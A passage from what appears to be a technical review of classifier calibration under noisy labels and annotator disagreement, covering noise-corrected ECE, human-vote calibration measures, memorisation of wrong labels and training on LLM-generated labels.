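a = (ã − e/(K − 1)) / (1 − e − e/(K − 1)).

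With nine labels, 20% of them wrong, and an observed accuracy of 69.2%, the true accuracy is (0.692 − 0.025)/0.775 = 0.86.

Penso corrects the ECE by applying this formula within each bin. Wrong test labels change a bin's accuracy but not its mean confidence, so the evaluator replaces the observed accuracy with the corrected one and averages the gaps between accuracy and confidence as usual. The evaluator only needs to know the average label error rate, not which labels are wrong.

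Annotators usually confuse some labels more than others. A noise matrix P describes this pattern. Its entry P(i, j) is the probability that a text whose correct label is i has j as its recorded label. For each bin, let M be the table showing the proportion of texts with each pair of predicted and correct labels, and let M̃ be the same table with recorded labels in place of correct ones. If annotators' mistakes depend only on the correct label, then M̃ = MP, so M = M̃P⁻¹. The bin's corrected accuracy is the sum of M's diagonal entries, where the predicted and correct labels match.

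### Estimating error rates without correct labels

Both formulas need the error rates, but an evaluator may have no correct labels to estimate them from. Hanada and Futami show that several annotators' answers to the same items can be enough for tasks with two labels.

Their method starts with a corrected label. Let f be the share of simple sentences that an annotator calls complex, and t the share of complex sentences that the same annotator calls complex. If A is 1 for the answer "complex" and 0 for "simple", the corrected label is

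U = (A − f) / (t − f).

With f = 0.20 and t = 0.95, the label "complex" becomes 1.07 and "simple" becomes −0.27. These values average 1 over truly complex sentences and 0 over truly simple ones, though they are not probabilities. If the annotator calls 87.5% of the sentences in a bin complex, the mean corrected label is 0.90, which estimates the true share of complex sentences. The noise-corrected ECE (NC-ECE) compares this mean with the mean predicted probability in each bin. With several annotators, the method averages their corrected labels and can give more weight to the more reliable annotators.

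A majority vote reduces the bias but does not remove it. If three annotators are each independently wrong 10% of the time, their majority is wrong 2.8% of the time. The classifier with 95% accuracy would then appear to have 92.5% accuracy.

One annotator's answers are not enough to work out how often that annotator is wrong. Hanada and Futami give an example in which the share of positive answers rises steadily from 35% to 65% as the predicted probability goes from 0 to 1. The classifier's calibration error is 0.125 if the annotator is wrong 20% of the time and 0.156 if the annotator is wrong 10% of the time, and collecting more answers from the same annotator would not show which is correct.

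Two annotators are enough if the evaluator also splits the sentences into two groups, one with low predicted probabilities and one with high. The six unknowns are f and t for each annotator and the true share of complex sentences in each group. The evaluator can also observe six shares, three in each group: how often the first annotator says "complex", how often the second does, and how often both do.

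The solution is easiest to follow if both annotators have the same error rates. If each calls a share q of a group complex, the share that both call complex is (f + t)q − ft. Suppose q is 0.26 in the low group and 0.74 in the high group, and the annotators agree on "complex" for 0.17 and 0.65 of the sentences. The line through these two points has a slope of 1 and an intercept of −0.09, so f and t add up to 1 and multiply to 0.09. This means f is 0.1 and t is 0.9. The true shares of complex sentences are then 0.2 in the low group and 0.8 in the high group.

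With three annotators, the groups are unnecessary. Three yes-or-no answers have eight possible patterns, whose frequencies add up to 1, so only seven of the frequencies are independent. There are also seven unknowns: f and t for each annotator and the overall share of complex sentences.

The method needs strong assumptions:

- An annotator's error rates do not depend on the classifier's score, once the correct label is fixed.
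- The annotators' mistakes are independent of each other, given the correct label and the score.
- At least one annotator is known to be better than chance, since otherwise swapping the two labels would fit equally well.
- With two annotators, the two groups have different shares of complex sentences.

For text, the first two assumptions are doubtful. A borderline sentence is hard for every annotator and often for the classifier too, so mistakes should cluster where the classifier's confidence is low. If annotators make the same mistakes, their agreement makes them look more reliable than they are. With two annotators and two groups, the data cannot reveal such a problem, because estimating the model's six unknowns uses all six observations and leaves none to test the model.

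Even when the assumptions hold, the estimate is noisy. In a simulation with three annotators, 8,000 items and a perfectly calibrated classifier, the NC-ECE was off by 1.3 points on average.

### Recalibrating on noisy labels

Wrong labels do more damage if an engineer uses them to adjust the classifier's confidence as well as to test it. If a calibrated classifier is 95% accurate but errors in the labels make it appear 86% accurate, recalibrating it on those labels will make it underconfident.

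Hanada and Futami tested this on four tabular datasets. They trained six kinds of classifier on the original labels and then simulated two to four annotators, with error rates between 2% and 30%. They fitted three recalibration methods to the simulated answers, with and without noise correction, and measured the ECE against the original labels. The methods were temperature scaling, histogram binning and Platt scaling, which multiplies the log-odds by one fitted number and adds another. On ACSIncome, a dataset for predicting people's income level from census answers, the ECE before recalibration was 6.6 points.

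| Method | ECE after fitting to averaged answers | ECE after fitting to corrected labels |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | 12.2 | 3.0 |
| Platt scaling | 12.3 | 2.4 |
| Histogram binning | 9.2 | 0.8 |

All three methods made calibration worse without the correction and better with it. However, on MEPS, a dataset on medical spending, temperature scaling raised the expected calibration error (ECE) from 10.7 to 12.1 points even with the correction. The simulated annotators were also designed to satisfy the method's main assumptions.

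Penso found a similar effect with medical images. With 20% wrong labels, ordinary temperature scaling raised the equal-mass ECE of a skin-lesion classifier from 3.5 to 18.8 points, while a version that minimised the corrected ECE lowered it to 3.0. Fitting the temperature on correct labels would have lowered it to 2.0. Penso also reports that the fitted temperature rose steadily with the share of wrong labels, as one would expect if the method corrects for label noise as if it were overconfidence.

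In that test, the noise rate was known. When Penso estimated the noise matrix during training instead, the correction failed on a set of chest X-rays in which more than 60% of images were labeled "no finding". With 5% of labels wrong, the ECE was 12.8 points with the correction and 5.9 without it, so a bad noise estimate can do more harm than ignoring a small amount of noise.

Hanada and Futami also ran a stress test with real human labeling mistakes. They used CIFAR-10N, which contains 50,000 small photographs, each with an original label and three more from different people. They reduced the labels to "animal" or "vehicle", recalibrated the image model CLIP with histogram binning, and then measured the ECE in three ways.

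| Version of the classifier | ECE against original labels | ECE against averaged answers | NC-ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before recalibration | 2.1 | 2.8 | 2.4 |
| Fitted to averaged answers | 4.4 | 0.5 | 4.7 |
| Fitted to corrected labels | 0.5 | 4.3 | 0.5 |

An evaluator who had only the three people's answers and averaged them would have chosen the worst version. The NC-ECE computed from the same answers was close to the ECE against the original labels each time, although nobody had verified its assumptions for this dataset.

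None of these experiments used text. Photographs of animals and vehicles almost always have one correct label, while many text tasks lack this property.

### When annotators disagree for good reasons

In *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree*, Baan, Aziz and colleagues (2022) studied natural language inference, the task of deciding whether a statement follows from a text, contradicts it or does neither. They used ChaosNLI, a dataset with 100 annotators' votes for each item. For the text "An elderly woman crafts a design on a loom" and the statement "The woman is sewing", 35 annotators said that the statement follows, 34 said that it contradicts the text, and 31 chose neither.

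A perfect model of these annotators would give each label a probability equal to its share of the votes. Its top label would always be the majority label, so its measured accuracy would be 100%. But its confidence would be only 0.35 for the sentence about the loom and would average about 0.75 over the roughly 1,500 test items, giving it an ECE of 0.25. RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT that the researchers had fine-tuned for the task, had a lower ECE of 0.14, even though its accuracy was only 74%.

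The size of this effect depends on how much annotators disagree in the dataset. A perfect model of the votes has an ECE of 1 minus the average majority share, and the ChaosNLI items were chosen because at most three of five earlier annotators had agreed on them. If only one item in ten were like these and the rest were unanimous, the perfect model's ECE would be 0.025.

When annotators disagree, scoring a model against majority labels can produce a high expected calibration error (ECE) even if the model's probabilities match the annotators' votes. Suppose the votes on every message in a test set split 60 to 40, and a model gives the more popular label a probability of 0.60. Its accuracy against the majority labels is 100%, so its ECE is 0.40. If each message is scored against the label of one randomly chosen annotator instead, the model's accuracy is about 60% and its ECE is close to zero.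 But ECE compares averages, so it can still miss errors on individual messages. If half the messages are unanimous and half split 60 to 40, a model that always assigns 0.80 to the more popular label also has an ECE near zero under this scoring, although its probability is off by 0.20 on every message.

Baan and colleagues therefore compare the model with the votes on each text separately. They propose three measures, where f is the model's probabilities and π the vote shares:

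- **Human entropy calibration error (EntCE):** H(f) − H(π), the model's entropy minus that of the votes. A negative value means that the model is more certain than the annotators.
- **Human ranking calibration score (RankCS):** the share of texts for which the model puts all the labels in the same order as the votes do.
- **Human distribution calibration error (DistCE):** ½ Σ_k |f_k − π_k|, the total variation distance. It is 0 if the probabilities equal the vote shares and 1 if they don't overlap at all.

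Suppose the vote shares are 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10, and the model's probabilities are 0.80, 0.05 and 0.15. The EntCE is 0.61 − 0.90 = −0.29. The model ranks the top label correctly but reverses the other two, so the text does not count towards RankCS. The DistCE is ½(0.20 + 0.25 + 0.05) = 0.25. EntCE alone can be misleading, because probabilities of 0.10, 0.30 and 0.60 would have an EntCE of zero while giving the highest probability to the label with the fewest votes.

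The researchers then applied temperature scaling to RoBERTa.

| Measure | RoBERTa | RoBERTa with temperature scaling | Perfect model of the votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.74 | 0.74 | 1.00 |
| ECE | 0.14 | 0.03 | 0.25 |
| RankCS (higher is better) | 0.62 | 0.62 | 1.00 |
| Average size of EntCE | 0.30 | 0.21 | 0 |
| Average DistCE | 0.26 | 0.22 | 0 |

Temperature scaling removed most of the ECE but brought the probabilities only slightly closer to the votes. The average signed EntCE went from −0.26 to 0.12, so the model went from more certain than the annotators to less certain. Fewer texts had very large errors, but fewer also had almost none. These results are a best case for temperature scaling, because the researchers chose the temperature on the test set.

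For comparison, they drew 20 of the 100 votes on each text and used the share of votes for each label as the prediction. Two such samples had almost the same distribution of DistCE values, with a total variation distance of 0.02. The distance between RoBERTa's distribution and that of a human sample was 0.50, or 0.45 after temperature scaling. The comparison slightly favors the human samples, because their 20 votes are also among the 100 that serve as the target.

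### Does uncertainty rise where people disagree?

When each text has only one label, a classifier's uncertainty might still show which texts are disputed. Alies, Merdjanovska and Akbik (2025) tested this in *Measuring Label Ambiguity in Subjective Tasks using Predictive Uncertainty Estimation*, on emotions in online comments, sentiment in film reviews and hate speech. They fine-tuned BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet on majority labels, then measured the correlation between the entropy of each model's probabilities and the entropy of the annotators' votes.

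| Method | Emotion | Sentiment | Hate speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single model | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.22 | 0.17 | 0.08 |
| Ensemble of five models | 0.22 | 0.21 | 0.07 |
| Single model trained on vote shares | 0.38 | 0.29 | 0.38 |

Ensembles and dropout did better than a single model, but even a correlation of 0.22 means the model's entropy explains only about 5% of the variation in the annotators' entropy. Training on vote shares helped more, but it requires the annotators' votes, which the developer in this scenario doesn't have.

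Alies and colleagues also used the scores to flag ambiguous texts, which here meant nearly all texts without a unanimous vote. The ensemble misclassified 39.8% of the film reviews. That is better than random guessing, but only three percentage points better than calling every review unambiguous, which would have misclassified 42.8%.

The correlation is probably weak partly because few people annotated each text, on average 2.8 for emotion, 3.1 for hate speech and 5.6 for sentiment. If 80% of all possible annotators would choose one label and 20% the other, three annotators picked at random will all agree 52% of the time, and the text will then count as unambiguous. This kind of chance agreement lowers the correlation even for a perfect uncertainty score.

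Some of the models' mistakes matched disagreements between annotators. For emotions, five of the single model's ten most common confusions, such as between neutral and approval, were also among the annotators' ten most common disagreements.

Keeping the individual votes can also make a classifier less confident when it is wrong. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) compared three classifiers on posts near the boundary between hateful and merely offensive. Average confidence on wrong answers was 0.71 for the classifier trained on majority labels, 0.65 for the one trained on vote shares, and 0.50 for the one with a separate output for each annotator. However, the classifier with separate outputs was also the least accurate on disputed posts, at 54.5%. Lower confidence on errors is useful only if confidence on correct answers stays higher, and these averages don't show whether it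 did.

### When the majority label is still the right target

The share of annotators who choose a label can differ from the probability that the label is correct. If 60% of annotators would call a post hateful, 0.60 is the right forecast of what one randomly chosen annotator would say. But a moderation system has to remove the post or keep it. If the platform's rule is to follow the majority, removal is correct, and a system that can predict the majority reliably should assign a probability close to 1 to removal being correct. An ECE of 0.25 for the perfect model of the votes is then accurate, because the model's probabilities understate how often its decisions match the rule.

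For such a system, the operator needs to know how many automatic decisions a panel would overturn, and calibration against majority labels measures this. The test panel should be the same size as the panel that sets the standard in practice. With a 60 to 40 split in the population, the more popular label wins in 68% of panels of five and about 98% of panels of 101, so a classifier that is calibrated against panels of five can look underconfident against panels of 101.

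The majority label also makes sense if the question has a correct answer and annotators sometimes miss it. *On the Calibration of Crowdsourcing Aggregators* (2026) treats the vote shares as a forecast of the correct answer. They are calibrated if an option with 60% of the votes is correct 60% of the time, but vote shares are often miscalibrated. Suppose two labels are equally common and five annotators are each right 80% of the time, independently. When they split three to two, the majority is right 80% of the time, so a classifier that reported the 60% vote share would be underconfident.

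Annotation guidelines can settle which case applies. Baan and colleagues (2024) describe a distinction between descriptive annotation, which encourages annotators to express different views, and prescriptive annotation, which asks them to apply one consistent view. If the instructions define exactly what counts as hate speech, a deviating vote is a mistake, and the noise corrections above are appropriate. If the aim is to record how readers react, averaging the votes removes the differences the dataset was meant to capture.

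According to *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* (2026), fitting probabilities to the annotators' distribution on disputed texts can be expected to worsen calibration against the majority label. An evaluator should therefore choose which of these two targets to use before choosing a recalibration method. If both matter, a system can report both the expected split among readers and the chance that its decision is right. Baan and colleagues (2024) recommend separating these two kinds of uncertainty.

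### Telling noise from ambiguity

Votes alone often cannot show whether annotators disagree because some made mistakes or because the text can reasonably be read in more than one way. Suppose there are two labels and annotators carelessly choose the wrong one 10% of the time. A clear text will then get a split of about 90 to 10. A text that one reader in ten understands differently will get about the same split even if every annotator is careful. Adding annotators would measure the split more precisely but would not reveal its cause.

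Asking annotators to explain their labels gives better evidence of which labels are wrong. *VariErr NLI* (Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues, 2024) had annotators relabel 500 natural language inference items and explain each label. The annotators then judged whether each explanation supported its label. A label with a valid explanation counts as legitimate variation even if few annotators chose it, and a label without one counts as an error. This took about four explanations and 15 judgements per item, so it is practical only for a sample. Of the automatic systems tested for finding these errors, GPT-4 did best but still did worse than people, though this may not hold for current models.

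Two or three annotators per text are enough to estimate error rates when there is one correct label, if the assumptions above hold. Comparing a model with the annotators' votes requires many more, because the votes vary by chance. Suppose the true vote shares are 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10. A model that gives exactly these probabilities would still have an average DistCE of 0.29 with three annotators, 0.23 with five, 0.11 with 20 and 0.05 with 100. With five annotators, a perfect model would score about as badly as the temperature-scaled RoBERTa did with 100.

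Having too few votes per text also gives the wrong models better scores. With a single vote, DistCE is one minus the probability that the model gives the annotator's label. On texts that split annotators 60 to 40, a model with the correct probabilities averages 0.48, while one that is certain of the more popular label averages 0.40, which is a better score because lower is better. Baan and colleagues describe DistCE as a proper score, but this holds only if there are enough annotators for the vote shares to be close to the true ones.

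To find out how many votes are useful for training, *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions* (2026) trained models on votes from 3 to 100 ChaosNLI annotators per text. It measured how much 100 votes improved results over majority labels, and what share of that improvement each smaller number of votes achieved. According to *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026), extra votes can stop helping at different points for matching the vote distribution and for ranking texts by uncertainty.

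A budget for comparing two systems can be spent on more texts or on more ratings per text. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) found that rating documents once each gave more stable system rankings than rating half as many documents twice each. In the simulations of *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024), the better choice depended on the metric. More items were better for a metric that counts how often each model wins, but more ratings per item were better for mean absolute error, where detecting a difference between two models on 1,000 items took at least 25 raters per item. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* also notes that the best allocation depends on the objective.

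An evaluator who needs both kinds of evidence can split the annotation budget. For example, 6,000 annotations could cover 1,000 texts with three labels each, to measure accuracy and estimate error rates, and another 150 texts with 20 labels each, to compare the classifier's probabilities with the annotators' votes.

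## What noisy training labels do to confidence

Wrong labels in the training data can make a classifier underconfident or overconfident. It becomes underconfident if it learns how often each label occurs among similar texts. If it instead memorises the label of each training text, its accuracy falls while its confidence stays high, so it becomes overconfident.

### Learning the frequencies of noisy labels

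Suppose random mistakes flip a share e of the labels in a training set with two labels. If a sentence has a true probability p of being complex, the share of such sentences with the label "complex" is

p̃ = p(1 − e) + (1 − p)e.

Expected cross-entropy is lowest when the classifier outputs p̃ rather than p. With e = 0.20 and p = 0.98, p̃ is 0.784 + 0.004 = 0.788. The classifier still predicts "complex" and is right 98% of the time, so it is underconfident by about 19 percentage points.

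As long as e is below 0.5, the formula moves every probability towards 0.5 but never past it. The chosen labels and the ranking of sentences by confidence stay the same, but the ranking becomes harder to learn. For example, probabilities of 0.98 and 0.80 become 0.788 and 0.68, so the difference shrinks from 0.18 to 0.108, and a classifier would need at least 2.8 times as many examples to estimate it equally well.

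In *On the Role of Dataset Quality and Heterogeneity in Model Confidence*, Zhao, Chen and Oymak (2020) proved that the confidence of a linear classifier with unlimited data equals one minus the share of wrong training labels, while its accuracy depends only on the test labels. They found the same pattern in a network trained on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. The network was overconfident when trained on the original labels but underconfident when each training label had a 30% chance of being corrupted.

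A developer who tests the classifier on held-out data from the same noisy set will not notice the problem, because the wrong test labels lower the measured accuracy by as much as the wrong training labels lower the confidence. Modeling the noise during training is one way to avoid the problem. Penso adds a layer that converts the network's probabilities into probabilities of the recorded labels, and removes the layer after training. In the example, the network could output 0.98, and the extra layer would convert this into the 0.788 that fits the labels.

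### Memorising individual labels

A large network can also memorize individual wrong labels, and further training then keeps raising its confidence, as the first section explained. Zhao and colleagues point out that confidence approaches 100% on new inputs as well as on the training data, without a matching rise in accuracy on the new inputs.

Label noise can make a classifier underconfident or overconfident, depending on whether it learns the label frequencies or memorises individual labels. As an extreme case, suppose every sentence has one clear label and a random 20% of the training labels are wrong. A classifier that has learned the frequencies is always right but has a confidence of 0.80, so it is underconfident by 20 points. A classifier that has memorised the training set gives each new sentence the recorded label of a similar training sentence. It is right 80% of the time with a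 confidence close to 1, so it is overconfident by almost 20 points. It is also equally confident in its errors and its correct answers, so ranking its predictions by confidence cannot identify the errors.

### Training length, early stopping and model size

BERT usually learns general patterns before it memorises wrong labels. In *Memorisation versus Generalisation in Pre-trained Language Models*, Tänzer, Ruder and Rei (2021) randomly changed up to half of the training labels, then fine-tuned BERT to find names of people, places and organisations in text. Performance on the validation data rose quickly, then stayed level for several epochs (passes through the training data). During this plateau, BERT's predictions differed from the wrong labels in its training set. It memorised those labels only later, and validation performance fell. With 30% noise, the best result during the plateau was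 0.9% below the result with clean labels.

The plateau depends on pre-training, since a BERT with random initial weights did not have one. Tänzer and colleagues did not measure calibration, but their results suggest that a classifier's confidence will be closer to the noisy label frequencies if training stops during the plateau, and that training much longer will bring the classifier closer to memorising the labels.

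Early stopping therefore protects accuracy but tends to leave the classifier underconfident. In the CIFAR-100 experiment, validation accuracy peaked at epoch 61 with noisy labels and at epoch 172 with clean ones. Zhao and colleagues attribute the underconfidence mainly to stopping before the network fits all the training labels. The effect should be stronger still if the developer stops at the lowest validation loss and the validation labels are noisy too, because that loss is lowest when the predicted probabilities match the noisy label frequencies.

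Whether models learn the correct answers before they memorise the wrong ones varies between experiments. In *Reason to Rote* (2025), language models learned addition from examples that included wrong sums. By step 4,000, they gave the correct answer to nearly all the training problems that had been labelled with wrong sums, and they memorised the wrong sums later. But in *Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence* (2026), also on arithmetic, models memorised the wrong answers faster than the correct ones. Larger models memorised the training data sooner, so after the same number of training steps, a small model's predictions can still be close to the label frequencies when a large model has already memorised much of the data.

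However, model size alone does not predict how much label noise reduces accuracy. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) compares three generative models on classifying reviews as positive or negative. With 40% of the training labels flipped, accuracy fell from 91% to 76% for GPT-2 (124 million parameters), from 94% to 58% for Qwen2 (0.5 billion) and from 94% to 85% for Llama-2 (7 billion). Qwen2's result is close to the 60% expected from a classifier that copies the labels of similar training texts, although accuracy alone cannot prove that it did so. The training methods also differed, updating all of GPT-2's weights but only small sets of weights added to the other two models.

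### Types of label noise

The effect on confidence also depends on which labels are wrong.

| Type of noise | The chance of a wrong label depends on | Effect on a classifier that learns the frequencies |
|---|---|---|
| Symmetric | Nothing | Confidence falls, but the chosen label stays the same |
| Class-dependent | The correct label | Confidence falls more for some labels, and borderline texts can change label |
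| Instance-dependent | The text itself | Confidence can be high on a wrong label |

With symmetric noise, a wrong label is equally likely to be any of the other labels. Suppose there are four labels and 70% of the recorded ones are wrong. Among clear examples of one topic, the correct label has a share of 0.30 and each of the others has 0.23. The correct label is still the best answer, but with a confidence of only 0.30. This helps explain a result for BERT trained on news articles with four topics. *Is BERT Robust to Label Noise?* (Zhu, Hedderich and colleagues, 2022) reports that 70% wrong labels reduced its accuracy by only about 10%. The paper does not report BERT's confidence, which may have been far below its accuracy.

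Class-dependent noise affects some labels more than others. Suppose annotators call 20% of simple sentences complex but make no mistakes with complex ones. For a sentence that is simple with probability 0.98, the learned confidence drops to 0.784. For one that is complex with probability 0.98, it rises slightly, to 0.984. If a sentence has a 0.40 probability of being complex, the classifier learns 0.52 instead, so its answer changes from "simple" to "complex". Zhao and colleagues observed a similar imbalance with images, where their networks tended to be underconfident on the noisier classes and overconfident on the cleaner ones.

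Instance-dependent noise can cause confident errors even without memorisation. The English training data of Khallaf and Sharoff contain about 341,000 Wikipedia sentences, all labelled complex, and 22,000 Vikidia sentences, all labelled simple. If short, plain sentences made up 10% of the Wikipedia set and 60% of the Vikidia set, about 72% of these plain sentences would be labelled complex. A classifier that learned this frequency would wrongly label every such sentence complex, with a confidence of 0.72.

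Experiments confirm that classifiers are less robust to real label noise than to random flips. Zhu, Hedderich and colleagues also used Hausa news headlines labelled by simple rules, one of which used a list of African countries to identify the topic "Africa". About half of these labels were wrong, and BERT's accuracy was up to 35% lower than with clean labels. With random flips, the training loss separated wrong labels from correct ones well, with an AUROC above 0.90. The separation was much worse with the rule-based labels, which suggests that BERT learned the wrong and correct labels at similar rates.

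*NoiseBench* (2024) found the same contrast between simulated and real label noise for recognising names in text. With simulated noise, the model at first agreed more with the clean labels than with the noisy ones it was training on, but with real mistakes by people and automatic systems, it fitted the noisy labels from the start. Early stopping therefore protects less reliably against real mistakes than tests with randomly flipped labels suggest.

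### Khan and Misri's experiment

Khan and Misri measured accuracy and confidence at several levels of label noise in *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need* (November 2026). Their classifier, Laya, is based on ModernBERT-large, a newer relative of BERT with about 395 million parameters. It reads a message and a multiple-choice question, such as which department should handle a support ticket, and gives each possible answer a probability.

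A language model wrote 2,818 training examples and 1,065 test items. It wrote each message to fit an intended answer, then answered the question without access to that answer. Khan and Misri kept only the examples where the two answers matched. They then replaced some of the training labels and left the test labels unchanged. In the symmetric runs, the new label was a random wrong answer. In the confusable-pair run, it was always the wrong answer that classifiers trained on clean labels rated most likely, so questions about logging in were labeled as questions about passwords.

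| Training labels | Accuracy (%) | Mean confidence (%) | Confidence minus accuracy (points) | ECE (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean (average of four runs) | 86.9 | 93.5 | +6.6 | 7.0 |
| 10% symmetric noise | 86.7 | 82.1 | −4.6 | 6.4 |
| 20% symmetric noise | 83.5 | 71.2 | −12.3 | 13.1 |
| 40% symmetric noise | 78.1 | 53.8 | −24.3 | 24.4 |
| 20% confusable-pair noise | 79.4 | 72.2 | −7.2 | 8.9 |

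Confidence fell by about as many points as the percentage of wrong labels, while accuracy fell much less. With 10% noise, accuracy hardly changed, and the classifier disagreed with one trained on clean labels on 8.1% of the test items. Two runs with clean labels disagreed on 9.5%, so the noise had no visible effect on the answers. But confidence went from 6.6 points too high to 4.6 points too low.

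The ECE did not reflect this change of direction and fell slightly, from 7.0 to 6.4. A developer who looked only at the ECE might conclude that the noise had not harmed calibration. Applying the usual correction for overconfidence would then make the classifier worse.

The confusable-pair run has a lower ECE than the run with 20% symmetric noise (8.9 compared with 13.1) only because its classifier makes more mistakes. Average confidence is nearly the same in both runs and is below accuracy, so lower accuracy means a smaller gap between the two.

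In a separate test with clean labels, training for longer made calibration worse. On 143 examples, going from 4 to 54 epochs raised the ECE from 6.7 to 20.6 points, while accuracy rose only from 74.3% to 76.2%. On 564 examples, going from 4 to 20 epochs raised the ECE from 5.3 to 13.1 points. Growing overconfidence is the likely cause. But no run combined long training with wrong labels, and Khan and Misri did not check whether the classifier had memorised its training labels, so the experiment does not show how memorising wrong labels affects confidence.

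The underconfidence is hard to interpret mainly because Laya's training program also rescales the probabilities. It fits temperatures on 10% of the training examples, which contain the same share of wrong labels as the rest. This step alone could lower the confidence, as in the recalibration experiments in the previous section.

These results are not enough to distinguish between the two explanations. With 20% symmetric noise, the frequency formula, applied to the clean classifier's average confidence, predicts an average confidence of about 75%, while rescaling to match the noisy labels exactly would give about 68%. The observed average is 71%, between the two. The CIFAR-100 result suggests that noisy training alone can cause underconfidence, but it comes from images and a different kind of network.

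Each noise setting had only one run. The four clean runs had ECEs between 6.6 and 7.3, so chance is unlikely to explain the differences at 20% and 40% noise, though noisy runs may vary more than clean ones. A second language model disagreed with 3.5% of the test labels. Correcting those labels could change the measured accuracy by at most 3.5 points, too little to reverse the sign of any gap in the table. The training loss was designed to improve calibration, so the results may differ for ordinary fine-tuning. All the texts came from one generator, and the study provides no evidence about mistakes by human annotators.

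### Removing noisy sentences

If wrong labels cause the problem, a developer can try to find and remove them. In the running example, Khallaf and Sharoff trained multilingual BERT on Wikipedia and Vikidia sentences and tried several ways of filtering them. One method grouped the sentence vectors and removed outliers. Others removed sentences with a high training loss or used co-teaching, in which two models select low-loss examples for each other. Khallaf and Sharoff also tried label smoothing, which softens the training targets (covered in the section on repairs). They tested the trained models on manually cleaned sentences.

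The classification AUC is the chance that the classifier gives a random complex sentence a higher probability of "complex" than a random simple one. Filtering with the best single method raised it from 0.52 to 0.92 for English, but only from 0.92 to 0.94 for French, which had more than six times as many sentences.

The English improvement looks like strong evidence that noise was the problem, but the number of sentences removed makes this doubtful.

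| Filter for the English data | Sentences removed | Classification AUC |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.52 |
| Flagged by both co-teaching and label smoothing | 476 (0.13%) | 0.92 |
| Outliers among BERT vectors | 3,037 (0.84%) | 0.92 |
| High training loss | 24,525 (6.75%) | 0.83 |
| Co-teaching | 157,979 (43%) | 0.78 |

A failed training run is a more likely explanation for the unfiltered classifier's near-chance score than the 476 sentences the filter removed from about 363,000. The classifier may have given nearly every sentence the majority label, since 15 out of 16 English sentences were labeled "complex". The unfiltered French classifier scored 0.85 on English sentences, although its training labels came from the same kind of source. Repeating the unfiltered run with other random seeds, and removing 476 random sentences for comparison, would show how much of the gain came from the filter.

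Khallaf and Sharoff also examined 230 English and 237 French sentences that three methods had all flagged. They report no reason to suspect noise in 38.7% of the English sentences and 33.1% of the French ones. (The counts in their table, 92 and 78, give 40.0% and 32.9%.) Only 46 English and 62 French sentences had the wrong label. The most common problem was damaged text, such as fragments and leftover formatting codes. Automatic filters therefore remove many good sentences, and much of the noise they find is not label noise.

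The classification AUC also doesn't measure whether the classifier is less confident when it is wrong. Suppose a classifier gives three simple sentences probabilities of 0.45, 0.48 and 0.80 of being complex, and gives two complex sentences 0.85 and 0.90. Every complex sentence ranks above every simple one, so the classification AUC is 1. The classifier makes one mistake, on the simple sentence with 0.80. It is more confident in this answer than in two of its correct answers and less confident than in the other two, so the error-detection AUROC is 0.5. An increase in classification AUC from 0.52 to 0.92 therefore shows that the classifier separates simple from complex sentences better, but not that its calibration or error ranking has improved.

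### Training on labels from a language model

Many developers now use a large language model to label the training texts for a smaller classifier, and the mistakes in these labels are rarely random. In *Calibrating Pre-trained Language Classifiers on LLM-generated Noisy Labels via Iterative Refinement*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2025) compared such mistakes with simulated noise on SemEval, where the task is to name the relationship between two things in a sentence. About half of the training labels were wrong under both kinds of noise.

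| Source of the wrong labels | BERT's accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Random flips to any other label | 65.1 |
| Simulated instance-dependent noise | 59.8 |
| Llama-3-70B, without examples in the prompt | 51.6 |
| Flips to one similar label | 41.0 |

Llama was right on 47.5% of the test items, so BERT did only slightly better than its teacher. On the other three tasks, with the same kind of prompt, BERT's accuracy was within three points of Llama's. BERT can average out Llama's random mistakes, but it tends to reproduce mistakes that follow a pattern. It may be highly confident in them, and a test set labelled by the same language model would count them as correct. Ye and colleagues measured accuracy, not calibration, despite the word "calibrating" in the title.

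*Feeding LLM Annotations to BERT Classifiers at Your Own Risk* (Lu and Smith, 2025) reports that BERT models trained on LLM-generated labels were less accurate than those trained on correct labels. Their results also varied more between runs, and they stopped improving earlier. Filtering the labels by entropy and combining several models helped only partly.

Having the language model label each text several times does not reliably reveal its mistakes either. *Knowledge Distillation in Automated Annotation* (2024) had GPT-4 label each text three times and removed those with inconsistent labels, which cut the training set from 1,250 texts to just over 1,000. Training BERT on the filtered set lowered its average F1 by 0.004. Repetition can expose texts that GPT-4 labels inconsistently, but not mistakes it makes every time, and the smaller training set may have cancelled out any benefit.

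Another approach includes the language model's confidence in the training data. In *Assessing and Mitigating Miscalibration in LLM-Based Social Science Measurement* (2026), the language model gives each text a label and a confidence between 0 and 100. If it labels a text "complex" with a confidence of 80, BERT trains on probabilities of 0.80 for "complex" and 0.20 for "simple". The paper reports a lower ECE for BERT than for the language model's stated confidence, and attributes this to averaging over many noisy confidence scores. But averaging cannot remove a consistent bias. If the language model gives a confidence of 90 for a type of text it labels correctly 70% of the time, BERT will learn 0.90.

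### Does noise hide the errors?

Few studies of text classifiers measure how noisy training labels affect error ranking. Most report only accuracy or F1, though Khan and Misri also report calibration. Khallaf and Sharoff come closest, measuring how well different uncertainty scores detect classification errors on noisy, multilingual text. They compare scores and languages, but not classifiers trained with different amounts of label noise.

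The frequency formula suggests that moderate symmetric noise should do little harm to ranking when there are enough examples, whereas memorised or systematic mistakes could do a lot. Khan and Misri provide indirect evidence on this. The correct answers that became wrong under noise came first from the quarter in which the clean classifier had been least confident, so the new errors were mostly where that classifier had low confidence. This doesn't show whether the noisy classifiers also had low confidence there. Khan and Misri saved the probabilities for every test item in every run, so the error-detection AUROC at each noise level could be calculated from their files without new training.

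## What happens to confidence when the text comes from somewhere else

People rarely use a classifier only on the kind of text it was trained on. A publisher may train one on graded textbooks and run it on news, or a company may train one on last year's messages and run it on this year's. Calibration is always relative to a particular collection of text, and training does nothing to ensure that a classifier calibrated on one collection will be calibrated on another.

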